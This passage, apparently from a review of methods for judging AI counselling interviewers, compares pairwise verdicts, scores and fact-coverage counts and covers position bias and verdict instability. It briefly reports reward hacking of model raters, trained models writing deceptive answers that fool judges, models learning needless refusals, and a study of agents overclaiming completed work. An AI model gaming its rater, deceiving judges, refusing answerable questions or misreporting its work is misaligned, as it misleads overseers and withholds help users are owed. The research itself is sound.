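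Most cycles disappear with averaging. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among their 20 models when they averaged over all the instructions and both presentation orders. But they found that the size of a win depended on the opponent, so a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed baseline can rank them differently if the baseline changes. When they used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. A round-robin with a Bradley–Terry fit matched human rankings slightly better than the usual fixed baseline did.

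An average can also hide cycles concentrated in a few cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examined verdicts on 16 summaries of each of 100 documents. The overall rate of cycles was low, but 33% to 50% of documents, depending on the rater, had at least one. A document needed only one cycle among its 560 possible groups of three summaries to be counted, but in one rater's worst document, 30% of the groups formed a cycle. Removing the cycles hardly improved the overall ranking, so they are more useful as a sign that the verdicts on a particular document or client are unreliable.

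*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties account for 85–90% of inconsistencies in pairwise judgements, as when a rater calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. A reasonable rater could do this if the differences between A and B and between B and C were too small to notice. A Swiss tournament can miss cycles because it plays only some of the matches, so three models may never all play one another.

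### Using verdicts to train an interviewer

A developer can also use verdicts to improve an interviewer. Chen and colleagues first trained a *reward model*, which gives a reply a score on a chosen dimension. They used pairs of replies from the tournament and trained it to score the winning reply higher. The formula is the Bradley–Terry one again, with scores in place of strengths:

P(first reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

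They then trained a counsellor based on Qwen3-8B, a small general model. For each client message, it wrote eight replies, and the reward model scored them. Training made replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Chen and colleagues compared the trained model with its original version on 100 new clients, to check that it had learned more than how to answer familiar ones. The trained model won 59.5% of comparisons, lost 26.0% and tied 14.5%, though the paper's introduction gives 62 wins to 25 losses. It improved on nine dimensions. The reported win rates rose from 4% to 92% on diversity and from 31% to 82% on empathy.

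The trained model got worse on crisis handling, suggestions and ethics. Chen and colleagues think general models start out cautious and ready to give direct advice, and that counselling training may weaken both tendencies. They still consider the trained model effective for therapy. But these three losses shouldn't be weighted the same as gains such as less repetitive wording, because a worse reply to a teenager who is stockpiling pills could lead to a death. An overall win rate weights them equally, so a developer who looked only at that number would have released the new version.

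The gains also need a check from outside the training loop. The reward model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, and Chen and colleagues do not report any counsellor's judgement of the trained model. The largest gain was in diversity, which counts distinct word sequences and is probably the easiest dimension to raise without improving the counselling.

Studies outside counselling show how much a model rater's preference for certain wording can inflate scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding wording the rater favoured, and the increase looked like real progress. Nobody had told the optimiser to exploit the rater, but imitating the favoured phrases was an easier way to raise the score than doing the task more precisely. Six rounds of refining another rater's instructions, guided by 54 expert-labelled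 examples, didn't solve the problem.

Stronger raters can also be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared models trained using raters that reason before answering with models trained using raters that don't. Models trained with the simpler raters soon learned to exploit them. Models trained with the reasoning raters scored well even when judged by the larger model that had supplied the raters' training examples, but they did so by learning to write deceptive answers. These answers also fooled other model raters and earned high scores on a popular benchmark.

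A panel of model raters can fail in the same way if its members share a weakness. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the rater had judged that kind of answer doubtful during training. Using several raters didn't help when they all made the same judgement.

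## Comparing transcripts, scoring them, or measuring what the interview obtained

In ESC-Judge and PsychePass, a rater chooses the better of two interviews. Researchers can also have the rater score each interview separately, or skip the ratings and count how many of the client's facts the interviewer obtained. Which interviewer does better sometimes depends on the method.

### Why a second transcript helps

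Chen and colleagues chose comparisons for PsychePass because a rater who sees only one interview has only a vague standard to judge it by. Scores then cluster in a narrow range, which makes it hard to tell good interviewers from mediocre ones. A second transcript gives the rater something concrete to compare with the first.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much scores cluster, using chatbots' replies to 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 scored the replies from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two replies to the same prompt got the same score about two thirds of the time. On a further set of 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied in 59.8% of cases and direct comparisons in only 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one reply, and GPT-5's direct comparisons picked that reply 78.5% of the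 time.

Comparison can also reduce disagreement between raters. Suppose one rater dislikes short replies and marks a terse interviewer down with every client. Adding clients won't remove this error, because it recurs with each of them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, expresses the resulting limit on a single rater's reliability as

ceiling = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

where σₛ² is the variation in scores that comes from differences between the systems under test, and σₛⱼ² is the variation that comes from raters' likes and dislikes of particular systems. If the first is 6 and the second is 4, reliability can't exceed 0.6, however many conversations the rater reads. With nine model raters and a 0–5 scale, Anand found ceilings between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of prompts. When four raters chose between two replies instead, the ceiling rose to 0.986.

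The advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Anand's nine raters included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and the six current models alone had ceilings of 0.80 to 0.93. The comparison test was also small, with 11 systems in the final analysis. On one set of prompts, Anand raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 by replacing the general scale with the benchmark's own, which runs from 1 to 10 and comes with reference answers for some questions.

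Clustered scores can still rank items in the right order. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which a model rated most research papers 6 or 7, and comparisons picked out more highly cited papers than the ratings did. In its own test against human scores, the advantage of comparison disappeared after recalibration, which suggests that comparison improves where papers land on the scale but not their order.

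Averaging scores over many clients can show which interviewer is rated higher, even when the two often tie on individual clients. Suppose a rater gives every interview either 4 or 5. Interviewer A gets a 5 with 60 of 100 clients, and interviewer B gets a 5 with 40. If the scores are independent, the two will tie on about 48 clients, but A will still have the higher average, 4.6 against 4.4. Pairwise comparison therefore helps most when there are few clients or when the verdict on each pair matters, as when developers use the verdicts for training.

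### What a preference leaves out

In a pairwise comparison, an interviewer can win even when both interviewers failed to ask an essential question. For example, a client might say that some nights she hopes she won't wake up. One interviewer replies that this sounds exhausting and asks about her job, while the other suggests less coffee after lunch. Most raters would prefer the first, although neither interviewer asked whether she was thinking of suicide.

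Failures like this can be common. When clinicians rated sessions by a small untrained model for TherapyGym, Huang and colleagues found that it had failed to address a crisis in half of them. If two such interviewers fail independently, both will fail with a quarter of their clients, and the judge will still return a verdict on each of those pairs. A tie would not reveal the failure either, because two excellent interviews can also tie. Ratings built from the verdicts have the same problem, because they would not change if every interviewer in a tournament became worse by the same amount.

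Raters also pick winners when they see hardly any difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two OpenAI models picked winners even though the average scores they gave the replies differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

### Whether comparison magnifies irrelevant differences

A more serious objection is that comparison draws a rater's attention to any difference between two texts, including differences that shouldn't affect the judgement. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models as raters. They first recorded which of two chatbot replies each rater preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing reply to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. The raters judged the pair again, both by direct comparison and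 by scoring each reply from 1 to 7. If a rater now favoured the rewritten reply, its preference had flipped.

In a second test, replies had to follow formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Raters judged pairs of replies that both followed every instruction and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Rater | Flips, scoring | Flips, comparison | Correct ties, scoring | Correct ties, comparison |
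|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9% | 33% | 85% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 9% | 38% | 93% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10% | 38% | 87% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 9% | 32% | 88% | 7% |

Preferences flipped in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of scorings. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The raters almost never called a tie in a comparison, although they had that option and had instructions to ignore length.

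Scores resisted the rewriting, but not simply because they are too coarse to register differences between replies. Tripathi and colleagues paired a reply that followed all three of its formatting instructions with an assertive reply that broke one, two or three. In direct comparison, the two larger models often preferred the assertive reply, especially when it had broken only one or two instructions. Their scores still identified the better reply about as well as before.

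Tripathi and colleagues also applied the assertive rewriting to the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard. These models climbed sharply in the ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed much less.

It is less clear how many flips count as errors. The model that rewrote the replies was stronger than most of the models that wrote them, and it may have unintentionally improved them. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone. Counselling raises a further difficulty because tone is part of the skill. A more considerate reply can affect whether a grieving client keeps talking, even if tone is irrelevant to a requirement such as writing three paragraphs.

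Later work confirms only part of the finding. Landesberg found comparison more accurate than scoring with GPT-5 as the rater, and Anand found that raters disagreed less when comparing, but neither planted irrelevant features in the replies. Huang and colleagues planted such features but tested only scores. In 320 counselling sessions, they rewrote a few of the therapist's turns, either adding terms from cognitive therapy or making the turns longer and smoother. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.232 for the originals, 0.228 with the added terms and 0.227 for the longer version. Irrelevant features therefore seem to have little effect on scores in counselling too. The evidence that comparisons are much more vulnerable to them still comes from four open models released in 2024, all far weaker than current raters.

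### Scoring interviews with simulated clients

In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) scored twelve interviewer models. Each model held a 20-turn session with each of 50 simulated clients, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the sessions from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Clinical psychologists helped write the criteria, which draw on the American Psychological Association's guidelines for supervising therapists.

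| Criterion | What the interviewer should do | Lowest and highest model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | Use therapeutic knowledge correctly and fit it to the client | 2.18–3.79 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | Keep boundaries and treat the client with respect | 2.31–4.58 |
| Assessment and response | Understand what the client says and adapt to it | 2.28–3.67 |
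| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | Build a collaborative relationship | 2.28–4.03 |
| AI-specific communication quality | Write naturally and concisely, without inventing facts | 1.75–3.11 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average score of 3.83. A tournament would have shown only that it won, but the scores also show that it was mediocre and that its worst fault was the way it wrote. The psychologists' comments help explain the low scores. One interviewer gave a severely depressed client with little energy four options to choose from, and several supplied every solution without first asking the client for ideas. Average scores also fell when sessions ran to 40 turns.

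To check the model rater, four psychologists scored 60 sessions, in which three interviewers had each met the same 20 clients. Two psychologists' scores put interviewers who had met the same client in the same order in 53–76% of cases, depending on the psychologists. The model rater's scores and a psychologist's gave the same order in 56–77% of cases. The model rater therefore agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another, but this was a loose standard, since guessing would give about 50% agreement.

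We can't infer a low risk of harm from these scores. Pombal and colleagues removed their criterion for crisis management, along with the high-risk clients, because the models either handled crises in uniformly safe ways or refused to take part. The psychologists also found the remaining clients too open and compliant.

Huang and colleagues kept safety in TherapyGym but recorded it separately from skill. Their rater scores a ten-turn session on the eleven items of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. It also answers four yes-or-no questions about whether the interviewer gave medical advice or failed to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily functioning. The separate safety answers show a missed crisis even when the session was warm and well structured.

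To validate the rater, Huang and colleagues collected 993 ratings of 116 simulated sessions from two practitioners trained in cognitive therapy. The best model rater's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the experts', compared with 0.58 between the experts themselves. Huang and colleagues describe the 0.56 as an average over all eleven items, but it is the average of the nine items in their table. They dropped the other two, guided discovery and the application of techniques, because the experts agreed too little on them. The correlation therefore leaves out two items that are central to cognitive therapy and among the hardest to judge.

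Their objection that preferences are hard to interpret applies mainly to overall verdicts. ESC-Judge, which they name as an example, gives a separate verdict for each dimension. These verdicts show which dimensions an interviewer won, but not whether the winner's empathy was adequate.

### What training changed, and by whose scale

Huang and colleagues then used the scores to train Qwen3-4B, a small general model. The reward for each session was the sum of its nine skill scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, minus 0.1 for each safety failure. The two practitioners rated 20 sessions from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. Average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

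The separate figures show where the trained model was still unsafe. It failed to address a crisis in 20% of sessions, down from 50%, and serious difficulty in functioning in 40%, down from 80%. Its rate of failing to address abuse stayed at 20%. A comparison of the two versions would have clearly favoured the trained model without recording these remaining failures.

Adding up scores raises the same weighting problem as the overall win rate in PsychePass. Huang and colleagues deducted only 0.1 from the model's reward for a missed crisis, the same as for losing 0.6 of a point on a single six-point skill. But when they removed even this small penalty, the rate of safety failures found by the model rater rose from 0.13 to 0.43.

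They also asked other raters to score sessions from before and after training, including a clinician who had no part in developing TherapyGym.

| Rater | Sessions rated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two practitioners | 40 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Outside clinician | 20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | 60 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

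Every rater put the trained model ahead, but they disagreed about how good it was. The usual benchmark for competence on the full scale is 40 points out of 66, which corresponds to 0.61. By this rough standard, the two practitioners and Claude would fail the trained model, while the other three raters would pass it. The three model raters read the same 60 sessions, so their disagreement can't be due to differences in the sessions. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that changing the model rater mostly preserved MindEval's ranking but shifted the scores. How far a score can be trusted to show an interview's quality therefore depends on how well the rater uses the scale.

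A score also depends on the theory behind the scale. Huang and colleagues had their rater model score transcripts of 133 motivational interviewing sessions led by human clinicians. The good sessions averaged 0.41 and the poor ones 0.13, while the same model gave the trained Qwen3-4B 0.59. This doesn't show that a small language model is a better counsellor than skilled humans, because the scale gives points for cognitive therapy practices such as setting an agenda and assigning homework. A motivational interviewer may have no reason to do either, and the good human sessions averaged only 0.16 and 0.14 on those items.

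### Counting what the interviewer found out

Because the client profile shows what the client could have revealed, researchers can also measure how much of it the interviewer obtained, without asking whether anyone liked the interview. Evoke-Sim reports a related measure, the share of sessions that reached the goal, which depends on what the interviewer got the client to reveal and commit to.

In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test of psychiatric interviewing on this idea. It has 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. Each patient opens with one complaint and keeps the rest of the profile hidden. When the interviewer asks a question, a program identifies the relevant item in the profile and gives the patient model only that item, already worded as an everyday experience. If the question matches no item, the patient expresses uncertainty or says the problem is absent.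 Each new fact can therefore be traced to the question that obtained it.

The interviewer also lists the diagnoses it is considering at every turn. Shin and colleagues compare this list with the diagnoses that remain possible given what the patient has said so far:

overlap = diagnoses on both lists / diagnoses on either list

If three diagnoses remain possible and the interviewer lists one of them plus one that doesn't fit, the overlap is 1/4. At the end, they check how much of the evidence required for its own diagnosis the interviewer collected. Both confirming a symptom and ruling it out count. These are some of the results with GPT-5.6 Terra as the patient.

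| Interviewer | Correct diagnoses | Average turns | Required evidence collected | Question quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 8.4 | 69% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 15.1 | 73% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 7.3 | 67% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 11.5 | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 19.4 | 63% | 0.24 |

The first three interviewers are close in accuracy but work differently. GPT-5.4 collects slightly more evidence than Gemini 3.8 Flash but takes twice as many turns. A clinic might prefer either, depending on how much time its patients have. Llama's results show that an interviewer can collect sufficient evidence for the diagnosis it gives and still be wrong, which happened in 30% of its interviews.

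These measures are more objective than a preference, but they still depend on design choices. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the patient and judge, GPT-5.4 needed 10.6 turns instead of 15.1 and fell behind Gemini 3.8 Flash in accuracy. Two psychiatrists rated samples of the lists and questions, and their ratings correlated with the corresponding measures at only 0.43 and 0.46. Clinicians evidently value qualities in a question that the formula doesn't measure.

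### Good questions and kind words

In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both what interviewers found out and how they came across. They built simulated patients from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records and broke each record into facts. An interview's *coverage* is the share of those facts it brought out. Models trained to imitate experts' ratings scored the interviewer from 1 to 5 on professionalism and expressed empathy. The table includes the best language model on each measure.

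| Interviewer | Coverage | Professionalism | Expressed empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 82% | 4.25 | 1.22 |
| Medical trainees | 78% | 3.86 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 3.63 | 1.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 30% | 3.72 | 2.13 |
| MedGemma-4B | 26% | 2.57 | 2.16 |

The experts obtained the most facts but scored lowest for empathy. MedGemma-4B, which scored highest for empathy, missed about three quarters of the facts. A rater comparing their transcripts for empathy would probably choose the model, and one comparing them for professionalism would choose the experts. An overall verdict would depend on how the rater weighed empathy against professionalism.

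The low empathy scores don't show that the experts lacked empathy. The raters saw only text, in which a brief question may look cold, and even the best model scored barely above 2 out of 5. The check on the empathy rater was also rather lenient, since Yang and colleagues kept only test samples to which three experts had given the same score.

One of their cases shows the conflict in a single exchange. A patient reported constant anxiety and said that he sometimes heard strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether they were like whispering in his ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B said how frightening and exhausting this must be, told him he wasn't alone and invited him to say more. GPT-5.5 went on to obtain 90% of the facts but scored 1 for empathy. Qwen3-14B scored 4 for empathy but obtained 7.5% of the facts and never explored whether the patient was hallucinating.

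Counting facts may undervalue kindness. A patient in DIPSY answers a well-aimed question even if the interviewer asks it coldly. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't assess empathy, rapport or safety, although empathy and rapport affect how much real patients disclose. If the client had to trust the interviewer before revealing sensitive facts, as in PatientAct, the count would partly reflect rapport. Coverage also excludes discoveries outside the record, and an interviewer could raise it by interrogating the patient from a checklist.

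### The blood that nobody asked about

Suppose the bus driver's profile contains ten facts. One is that she has coughed up blood twice this month, which in a heavy smoker needs urgent investigation. She will say so if anyone asks about her cough. Interviewer A asks about her daughter and her father, reflects her answers well and hears her say she wants to quit, but never asks about the cough. Interviewer B is brisk and reflects little, but it asks about the cough, learns about the blood and tells her to see her doctor right away.

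| Format | Interviewer A | Interviewer B | Does it reveal A's omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on nine counselling dimensions | Wins 7 | Wins 2 | Only if the rater notices the blood in B's transcript |
| Average score from 1 to 6 | 4.5 | 3.2 | No |
| Facts obtained | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Not from the total alone |
| Check for the blood in particular | Missed | Found | Yes |

A rater who scores A's transcript alone can't know that anything is missing. TherapyGym's safety questions wouldn't help, because the interviewer can't have ignored blood that the client never mentioned. Comparison does slightly better here because B's transcript mentions the blood. The rater could infer that A's client had the same symptom, though B's client might have made it up. If B hadn't asked either, comparing the transcripts would give the rater no clue.

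The count of facts is based on the client's profile, so the omission lowers A's count whatever the other interviewer does. But A still has the higher total, because a fact about the client's daughter counts as much as one about coughing up blood. Only an item-by-item check shows what A missed, and someone has to mark the essential facts before the interviews begin.

### Which question each format answers

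Comparing transcripts suits a developer who has to choose between two interviewers of similar quality, particularly when their scores would cluster, provided that both interview the same clients and the rater isn't choosing on style. Someone deciding whether an interviewer is good enough for patients to use at all needs scores, separate answers on safety, and a rater whose use of the scale clinicians have checked. Only checking what the interviewer found out against the client's profile shows directly whether it missed a symptom.

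All three formats can use the same interviews. Scoring the 150 transcripts in ESC-Judge would take 150 readings, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 750, even if the rater judges all nine dimensions at once. A developer who has run the comparisons can therefore add scores and a check of essential facts with modest extra work, and look closely at any client with whom the preferred interviewer missed something important.

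## Order effects and verdicts that change on repetition

*Position bias* is a rater's tendency to favour the transcript it reads first, or the one it reads second, regardless of quality. A model rater may also change its verdict when it rereads the same two transcripts in the same order. Both problems matter most when the interviewers are close in skill, but they need different remedies.

### Measuring position bias

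Suppose a rater compares interviewers A and B on many clients, judging each pair of transcripts in both orders, with no ties allowed. A wins 70% of the time when its transcript comes first and 45% when it comes second. Its balanced win rate is the average, 57.5%, and position shifts the result by 12.5 points in either direction. A developer who used only one order would think A was much better if its transcript always came first, but would choose B if A's always came second.

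Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used the same idea with raters that answered on a scale from +2 (the first text is much better) to −2 (the second is). If *q* is the preference for a particular text and *b* is the bias towards the first position, then

verdict with that text first = *q* + *b*

verdict with that text second = −*q* + *b*

The position bias is half the sum of the two verdicts, and the preference is half their difference. On 500 comparisons of chatbot replies, the bias was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second position, and +0.89 for a Nemotron model, which favoured the first.

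A quicker test is to have the rater compare a text with itself. Nemotron called a tie in only 42% of these comparisons, but DeepSeek did so in 96% and Qwen in nearly all. Since DeepSeek and Qwen were still biased when the texts differed, this test can expose a strong bias but can't rule out a milder one.

Gondara and colleagues also ran small tournaments of four replies in which the first-listed reply always appeared first in its pairings and the last-listed reply always appeared second. Each reply should have won about 25% of the time, but Nemotron chose the first-listed reply in 67.5% of these tournaments, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one in 44.6%.

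The favoured position can also depend on the prompt's layout. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the model favoured the summary next to the article. Placing a client profile before or after two interviews might have a similar effect, so it is safest to measure the bias with the exact prompt used in the comparison.

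Stronger raters are generally less affected by order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the small Llama 3 8B model gave inconsistent verdicts 76% of the time when the order of two answers was reversed. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested newer raters on 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.4% of pairs and GPT-6 Luna for 78.5%. These raters compared single replies, so the figures may not hold for comparisons of two forty-turn interviews.

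### Bias and noise in changed verdicts

The share of verdicts that change with the order mixes bias with noise. If the two readings in the opening example are independent, the rater picks a different winner after the swap in 52% of pairs. In 38.5% of pairs it picks whichever transcript is shown first both times, and in 13.5% it picks whichever is shown second. The 25-point difference is twice the position effect. Without bias, these two outcomes would be about equally common.

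Zarei and colleagues' results include both kinds of rater. The researchers gave each rater the same prompts three times, which shows how often verdicts change on identical prompts. The table covers prompts that put the article last and didn't allow ties.

| Rater | Verdicts that changed on repetition | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
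| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always repeated its verdicts but changed nearly half of them when the summaries swapped positions. GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts were much less repeatable, and noise probably explains most of its changes after a swap. On the full set of articles, it favoured the first position in 11% of pairs and the second in 12%.

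### What each remedy costs

Researchers can randomise the order, judge each pair in both orders, or estimate the bias and remove it from the ranking. The table shows these remedies applied to the opening example, again with independent readings.

| Remedy | Readings per pair | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | A wins 57.5% on average | Any single verdict may depend on the order |
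| Both orders, averaged | 2 | A scores 57.5% | Twice the judging |
| Both orders, changed verdicts counted as ties | 2 | A wins 31.5%, B wins 16.5%, 52% tie | Twice the judging and many ties |
| Both orders, changed verdicts settled at random | 2 | A wins 57.5% on average | Twice the judging and added noise |
| Position effect estimated in the ranking formula | 1 | A wins 58% | An assumption about how the bias works |

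ESC-Judge's swap-and-tie rule flags pairs whose verdict depends on the order, but it discards any weak preference in them. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random when the two orders disagree. This lets the tournament continue, but the records then don't distinguish a randomly chosen winner from one preferred in both orders.

The last remedy adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) traces to work from the 1970s. In its simplest version, the transcript in first position has its strength multiplied by a constant *c*:

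P(A wins when first) = *c*π_A / (*c*π_A + π_B)

In the example, A's odds are 70 to 30 when it comes first and 45 to 55 when it comes second. A strength ratio of 1.38 and a *c* of 1.69 fit both results, and without the position effect A would win 58% of the time. Fitting the model takes only one reading per pair, provided the order varies across pairs. The simple version assumes that position has the same effect on every pair, which may be wrong if the rater relies on position more when two interviews are hard to tell apart.

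For estimating an overall win rate, judging a new pair is often more useful than judging the same pair twice. With 100 readings, a developer could judge 50 clients in both orders, or 100 clients once each with A first for half of them. The second plan usually gives a more precise win rate because every reading adds a new client, but it needs twice as many interviews and can't show which verdicts would change with the order.

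### Interleaving the stages in PsychePass

Chen and colleagues found in pilot experiments for PsychePass that swapping the transcripts still left one position winning much more often. They therefore stopped showing DeepSeek-R1 one complete session after the other and interleaved the two:

1. A program cuts both sessions into stages.
2. It shows the first stage of A's session, followed by the first stage of B's.
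3. For the second stage, it shows B's part before A's.
4. It continues to alternate. With five stages, the rater reads A1, B1, B2, A2, A3, B3, B4, A4, A5, B5.
5. Headings above the pieces point out which dimensions the rater should focus on there.
6. The rater judges the match again with the interviewers' roles exchanged.

The last step still matters because A leads three of the five stages in this example and B leads only two.

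| Presentation | First position wins | Second position wins | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions, with swapping | 56.8% | 37.5% | 5.7% |
| Interleaved stages, with swapping | 47.4% | 46.0% | 6.6% |

Swapping gives both interviewers equal time in the favoured position, but it doesn't change how often that position wins. The uneven split that leads Chen and colleagues to call the results from swapping alone unreliable would therefore remain even if swapping worked as intended. In the opening example, the first transcript wins 70% of the time when it is A's and 55% when it is B's, or 62.5% overall. That split is more uneven than the one in PsychePass, yet A's balanced win rate of 57.5% gives neither interviewer an advantage from position.

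The uneven split shows that swapping lost information. When the same interviewer wins in both orders, each position gets one win, so only comparisons whose verdict changed can create a gap between the positions. The gap of 19.3 points means the verdict changed in at least 19.3% of comparisons. Many of these were probably between models of similar quality.

Swapping the order could still leave the ranking unfair if position affected the two interviewers differently. If A gained 20 points from coming first but lost only 5 from coming second, its balanced win rate would be 7.5 points too high. This might happen if one interviewer's sessions were much longer. Chen and colleagues give no evidence of such a difference and don't report whether interleaving changed the ranking.

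The nearly even split after interleaving doesn't prove that the verdicts became reliable, since a rater that chose at random would produce one too. Chen and colleagues offer better evidence by checking consistency for each pair of models. After interleaving, verdicts changed with the order only when the models were close in ability. Without the same check on whole sessions, though, it is hard to tell how much of this consistency was due to interleaving.

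### What a rater may miss in pieces

Interleaving lets the rater compare how two interviewers handled the same stage without looking back across a whole session. But the rater never reads either interview straight through, and some qualities become clear only gradually. An interviewer may earn a client's trust over twenty turns, or open every reply with the same phrase. Interleaving may therefore make empathy and engagement harder to assess.

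A rater may also easily confuse the two clients, because they have the same name and history. Suppose the bus driver tells interviewer A about her father's death in the second stage but never mentions it to B. If B refers to the death in the third stage, it has invented a fact about its client. A rater that has just read A's session might instead credit B with remembering it.

A verdict can also depend on where a remark falls within a conversation. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, replaced one turn of a safe conversation with an unsafe one and asked models to rate the conversation's safety from 0 to 1. When the models read transcripts, moving the unsafe turn from first to last changed Llama 3.1 8B's rating by an average of 0.31, but Qwen2-Audio's by only about 0.03. A rater as sensitive to position as Llama might miss a poorly handled crisis at one point in an interview and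 notice it at another, whichever interviewer was shown first.

It is also easier to split sessions into stages in PsychePass than elsewhere because its script fixes when each stage begins. In an unscripted interview, one interviewer may reach the father's death by the sixth turn and the other may never reach it, so matching the pieces would itself require judgement. Counsellors could judge the same pairs to test whether the model rater agrees with them more often on whole or interleaved sessions, particularly on memory and progression.

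### Repeating the same comparison

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two replies to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. The *flip rate* is the share of a task's verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for one model and 13.9% for the other. About a third of tasks had no flips, while eight had flip rates above 20% for each model. One task reached 56%, and the rate could exceed 50% because ties were a third option.

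The raters' separate scores for the two replies were nearly equal, so Yagubyan concludes that comparison can turn a weak or non-existent preference into an apparently decisive verdict. This may be true of some pairs, but the scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left the raters little room to record any real differences they may have noticed.

The order of the replies also varied randomly between trials, so the flip rates include changes caused by position. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first reply in 72% of tasks, but GPT-4o-mini had written the first reply in each set, so the preference could be for its own writing.

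Setting the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so a rater that gives the same verdict every time may still depend on arbitrary wording in its instructions.

More clear-cut judgements can be much more stable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether reports of incomplete work admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed that the work was complete. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight answers matched in 91% of cases. Deciding which of two competent interviewers showed more empathy is probably closer to Yagubyan's harder tasks.

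### How many repetitions help

In Yagubyan's study, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three verdicts to reach 90% agreement with that majority and eleven to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, it took fifteen verdicts to reach 90%.

Repetition settles a lopsided comparison much faster than a close one. If a rater picks A in 90% of readings, the majority of three readings will be for A 97% of the time. If it picks A in only 60%, the majority will be for A 65% of the time with three readings and 75% with eleven.

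A majority over repeated readings also gives only the rater's most common verdict, which a consistent bias can make wrong. Suppose the figures from the opening example apply to a single transcript pair. A is preferred overall, but the rater picks it in only 45% of readings when its transcript comes second. If the rater always reads the pair in that order, A wins the majority 37% of the time with 11 readings and 24% with 51. More readings in the same order make the wrong winner more likely, so repeated readings should be divided equally between the two orders.

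Splitting the comparisons equally between the two presentation orders won't correct a bias that doesn't depend on position, such as a bias toward long replies. Using several copies of the same model as judges won't correct it either, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that the independence of the raters' errors matters more than the number of raters.

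For a ranking, extra clients are usually more useful than extra readings. A rater might pick A 90% of the time for half of the clients and 30% for the other half. With 100 clients and one reading each, the standard error of A's win rate would be 4.9 points. Ten readings per client would reduce it to 3.2, but further readings could never bring it below 3.0, because the clients differ. One reading for each of 1,000 clients would reduce it to 1.5. Repetition makes more sense when the verdict on a particular client matters, as when a developer is investigating a badly handled crisis.

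### When to allow ties

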